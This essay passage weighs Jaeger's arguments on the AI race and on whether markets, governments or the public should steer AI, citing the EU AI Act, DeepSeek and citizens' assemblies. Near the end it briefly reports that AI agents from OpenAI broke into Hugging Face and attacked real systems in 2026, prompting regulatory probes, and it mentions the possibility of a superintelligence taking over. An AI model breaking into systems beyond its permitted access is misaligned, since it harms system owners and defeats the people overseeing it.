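Jaeger predicted that the country with the most developed AI would most likely become the dominant economic and military power. Many people thought so at the time. The Globalist's *Will a Chinese "Sputnik moment" in AI Unleash Dynamism in the West?* (2018) quoted Vladimir Putin as saying that the nation that led in AI would rule the world. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence, 5G and the Future Balance of Power* made a similar prediction about AI and mobile networks together.

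More unusually, Jaeger wrote that the US and China were ahead of Europe "simply" because they had more data, not because they had better researchers, algorithms or programmers. Deep learning needed huge amounts of data, which companies such as Google and Tencent got from their users.

Jaeger's own blog post on China and Germany contradicts this. Jaeger listed computing power, data and experts as the three things AI needs, and said Europe lagged in all of them. Trained experts could start on $300,000 to $500,000 a year. The Chinese city of Tianjin alone had announced a $16 billion AI fund, enough to cover Germany's planned spending of €500 million a year for nearly 30 years.

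The three-part explanation has held up better. Today's language models learn first from public text and code, much of which developers anywhere can collect. Their further training doesn't require records of what a billion people bought or watched. Computing power is much harder to get. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found about 75% of the computing power in its dataset in the US and 15% in China. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip bans were a problem and money was not, which suggests that data alone doesn't decide the race.

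Researchers and algorithms matter too. DeepSeek came close to the leading American models in January 2025 despite the restrictions, partly through efficient design. Its V3 model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution (2025) found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China.

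Jaeger was right that the US and China would lead. In December 2026 the strongest public models are American, while the best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind.

It is less clear whether the leader will dominate. Other countries can run downloadable models themselves, so part of any lead spreads quickly. And Europe, which Jaeger described as a bystander, has the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the strongest models can't be downloaded, so a government that gets to use them first may still have a real advantage.

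## Who should decide how AI is developed

In the 2017 interview with ruprecht, Jaeger asked whether a small elite in Silicon Valley or a world public that values democratic debate should shape the future. Jaeger chose the public, partly because doing without the technology, leaving it to the market, or leaving it to governments looked worse.

### Doing without the technology

The computer scientist Bill Joy made the best-known case for giving up some technologies in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large industrial effort. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics mostly take knowledge, so small groups could use them to do enormous harm. He also warned that their products might copy themselves. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", in which people would stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

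In *Key technology Artificial Intelligence*, Jaeger disagreed with sceptics who reason that progress caused all the problems, so only less progress can solve them. Jaeger argued that new technologies have also been excellent at solving problems, and have reduced hunger, disease and the harm from extreme weather to a fraction of what earlier generations endured. Jaeger recommended Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which credits science and technology with much of this improvement and reports that the share of humanity in extreme poverty fell from about 90% to 10% in 200 years.

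That is a good reply to somebody who wants to abandon technology in general, but Joy wanted to give up only the most dangerous kinds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares likewise want to stop work on superintelligence, not on vaccines. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives another reason not to rely on the historical record. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and none has been black (a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it). But this doesn't prove that the urn contains no black ball, and nobody can put a ball back. Pinker can set this worry about AI aside because he doubts that a superintelligence would try to take over. Jaeger took that possibility seriously, so the argument from past progress is weaker coming from him.

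Jaeger did accept that society might refuse particular technologies. When ruprecht's interviewer asked whether people must do everything that is technically possible, Jaeger recalled Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Physicists*, in which a scientist hides in an asylum to keep dangerous discoveries from the world, and fails. Jaeger called Dürrenmatt's conclusion, that people will do whatever they can, somewhat fatalistic and thought society should also ask what it finds acceptable.

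### Leaving it to the market

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for markets in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that no planner could collect it. Prices let people act on it anyway. Applied to AI, his argument implies that companies should try many products and let customers find out which are useful, since no committee could know in advance.

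The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. He invests in AI companies and so stands to gain from this view, but people do die when a medicine arrives five years late. *Anticipating AI Instead of Preventing It*, from the European policy institute cep, takes a milder position. It argues that Europe should avoid excessive bureaucracy and govern the way digital technology itself works, with decentralised institutions that revise their decisions as they go.

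Jaeger told ruprecht that when science follows capitalist principles, the main questions are whether something is technically feasible and how much profit it will bring, not whether it is good for society. In *Supermacht Wissenschaft*, he argued in a chapter of about 35 pages that people must not leave such decisions to the market. The chapter covers the financial crisis, the "Silicon Valley Dream" and winner-takes-all competition. He was writing as someone who had worked in finance for 20 years.

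Economists would describe much of Jaeger's complaint as a problem of externalities, costs that fall on people outside a deal. Suppose an AI product will earn its maker €10 million but has a 1% chance of causing €5 billion of damage to others. The expected damage is €50 million, five times the profit. If the company doesn't have to pay for the damage, it will still make money by going ahead. Hayek's argument is strongest where buyers bear the consequences of what they buy, and it hardly applies to an AI system that breaks into a stranger's server.

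Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024) supports Jaeger with evidence from economic history. It notes that American patents have increased fourfold since the early 1980s, but argues that whether inventions make people prosperous depends on institutions, the type of technology and who controls it. In European Science-Media Hub's *Digital technologies and democracy* (2023), the political scientist Barbara Prainsack is concerned that the more public services rely on technology owned by companies that don't answer to the public, the more democratic control people give up.

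### Leaving it to governments

Governments can bind all competitors at once, which no single company can do, and can be voted out. Jaeger accepted a role for the state and reported in the guest article for R&M that experts were begging governments for laws on AI. But Jaeger complained that states had only ever intervened once a technology was "already 'out there'" and its dangers were obvious, which in future would be too late. Jaeger gave ruprecht the example of Angela Merkel, a physicist who, in Jaeger's telling, was willing to understand only after the Fukushima disaster that a nuclear plant becomes dangerous when its cooling fails.

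"Only ever" is too strong, because Germany's Embryo Protection Act has banned changes to the genes that people pass on to their children since 1991, about two decades before CRISPR made such changes practical. But David Collingridge described a problem with early laws in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Politicians may therefore act late even when they are paying attention.

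Jaeger thought Germany's AI strategy showed that politicians had noticed the technology but not understood its scale. The government adopted the strategy in November 2018, and the German Federal Government's *AI* presents "AI made in Germany" as a future brand for applications that serve the common good. Jaeger praised the strategy for promising ethical rules and a dialogue with society, which American and Chinese plans hardly mentioned. But he wondered whether these promises were more than "noble words", and thought the passages on safety sounded like an attempt to soothe the public. He contrasted these passages with a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who compared humanity to people in a car driving towards a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol before they reach it.

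Jaeger called Germany's €3 billion for AI "pocket money". He spread it over five years, but the European Commission's *Germany AI Strategy Report* gives the period as 2019–2025, or about €430 million a year, so the annual budget was even smaller than he thought. The warning that Germany would fall behind has held up. Stifterverband's *Schlüsseltechnologie künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) reports that the government's commission of experts on research found Germany and the EU losing ground in AI development.

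The EU's AI Act is a better test of whether states act too late, and the result is mixed. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, so the EU did not wait for a disaster. But the first draft mainly regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and contained no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, the kind of AI that came to matter most. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations and settled them only after ChatGPT had become famous.

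The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A common estimate of the operations is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces in its training data. For DeepSeek's V3, N is 37 billion and D is 14.8 trillion, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. V3 was thus below the threshold even though it came close to the leading American models, but the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds and can change the threshold. Wissenschaftlicher Beirat (2024), a German board of academic advisers, had already written that the rules would probably not fit some new uses of AI. It still welcomed a strong European AI Office,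 because providers then can't escape strict enforcement by moving to another member state.

On 2 August 2026, the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

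Governments reacted within months. By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web (October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both companies under its existing consumer protection powers (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), and California sued OpenAI in November. In December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations.

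This partly supports Jaeger. The authorities moved quickly by their own standards, but only after the agents had attacked real systems. Some lawyers also argue that the AI Act does not apply to these tests, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Act was designed for products, so it is weakest in the laboratory, where a new model's abilities first appear.

### Leaving it to all of us

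A chapter of Jaeger's book with Michel Dacorogna considers who could best shape the future of science. It begins with people in culture, journalists and the church as the supporting cast, then moves on to the elected government, the scientists themselves and finally "all of us".

Scientists get no more than a page, although there is a good precedent for them setting the rules. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. But their field was small, and few people had money at stake in it yet. AI research today depends on companies, a dependence Jaeger criticised in the interview.

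Most of Jaeger's proposals to ruprecht were about making the public better informed. Jaeger wanted schools to teach current scientific questions, people to use the internet and science blogs such as SciLogs, and journalists to report from scientific congresses as thoroughly as they do from the World Economic Forum in Davos. Jaeger also wanted to attend a Google conference as a reporter and find out how far the company had got with its quantum computer. *Globalization 4.0* is scathing about Davos, where more than 3,000 people, many of them powerful, meet every January under what Jaeger considered noble-sounding mottos. Jaeger placed most hope in people aged 20 to 30, because they are more global than earlier generations, but also wanted religious communities to take part.

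The political philosopher Jason Brennan doubts that the public is capable of such a task. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that most citizens know little about politics and have little reason to learn, since one vote almost never changes the result. Jaeger answered a similar question by saying that for over 150 years people have used machines they don't understand, and that few can explain a railway in detail. He said citizens don't need to become quantum physicists, but they should know what opportunities and dangers quantum physics brings. This answers the worry about technical knowledge better than it answers Brennan's point that citizens have little reason to learn.

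Jaeger also wanted people to think differently, with what he called "intellectual honesty". He borrowed the term from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and used it for openness in thinking and the will to know. He called this attitude spirituality, though not in a religious sense. *Supermacht Wissenschaft* adds a second requirement, the "Bayesian spirit", named after Bayes' rule, a formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 4. A test then gives a warning that is three times as likely if the system is unsafe as if it is safe. The odds become 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. An honest optimist should now be much more worried, though the system is still more likely safe than not, as an honest pessimist should admit.

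The manifesto at the end of the book runs to about 16 pages under four headings:

1. A right and a duty for everyone to have a say
2. Shared values and meaning
3. Clarity in thought and action
4. New economic structures and social systems

The word "duty" is the most unusual part, since democracies rarely require citizens to do more than vote or sit on a jury. Jaeger did not explain in the interview or in his essays on AI how discussion would become a decision. He did not say which body would make it, what rule would settle disagreements, or whether a company would be penalized for ignoring the result.

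Ireland used such a procedure in 2016, when it set up a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people and a judge. The assembly heard experts on the country's abortion ban and voted in favour of changing it. Parliament then put the question to a referendum, and 66% voted to lift the ban. AI has had only weaker versions. *AI and Democracy* (2025) reports on two round tables that the participation organisations Make.org and ifok held in 2024. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The participants influenced that model, but the company chose to run the experiment and was free to ignore its outcome.

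Public discussion can also take the place of decisions, as Metzinger found as a member of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission appointed the group's 52 members in 2018, and Jaeger discussed its proposals on the blog in early 2019. Metzinger had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The final guidelines of April 2019 listed them only as concerns. Häggström (2019), who had helped Metzinger with some of the drafting, shared his disappointment and agreed that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time".

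In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), the lawyer Michael Veale also criticized the group's recommendations, including over who was represented. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The group's work did have some effect. The European Commission says that the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which include human oversight and transparency, guided later legislation, and the AI Act now bans some kinds of social scoring. The group also had an online forum where the public could comment, though the Commission wrote the proposal. More than 1,900 people joined the forum's second assembly in 2020, according to the Commission.

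### Is there time to deliberate?

Jaeger warned that surrendering AI to "the American capitalists or Chinese communists could prove fatal". He used this sentence in two places. In the post about Germany's strategy, it follows the complaint about pocket money, and he argues for spending more to catch up. In the article for R&M, it follows the complaint that states act too late, and he argues for earlier democratic control. These aims can conflict, because if Europe hurries to catch up, it will be tempted to copy the system Jaeger criticised by giving its companies money and few rules.

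Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that democracies must develop it first. A comfortable lead would give them time to be careful. But democratic decisions are slow, so the lead would have to be long, and the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones. Ireland took about 18 months to get from the first citizens' assembly meeting on abortion to the referendum. The EU's AI Act took more than five years from proposal to enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models. At that pace, a law proposed today would take effect in 2032, years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers.

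Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is more time, because organisations take decades to adopt a powerful technology even after it works. Europe can also set rules without winning the AI race. Companies often follow EU rules everywhere because that is cheaper than making two versions of a product, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". But a company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024.

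Rivals can also agree to slow down together. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In November 2026 Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Limits on AI training would be harder to check than the test ban was, because explosions in the air leave radioactive traces that other countries can detect and training runs don't.

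The time available therefore depends on the decision. A school system can debate AI in its classrooms for two years and reverse its decision later if it was wrong. There may be less time to decide whether to let AI systems design their own successors, and Jaeger's proposals help least with that decision.
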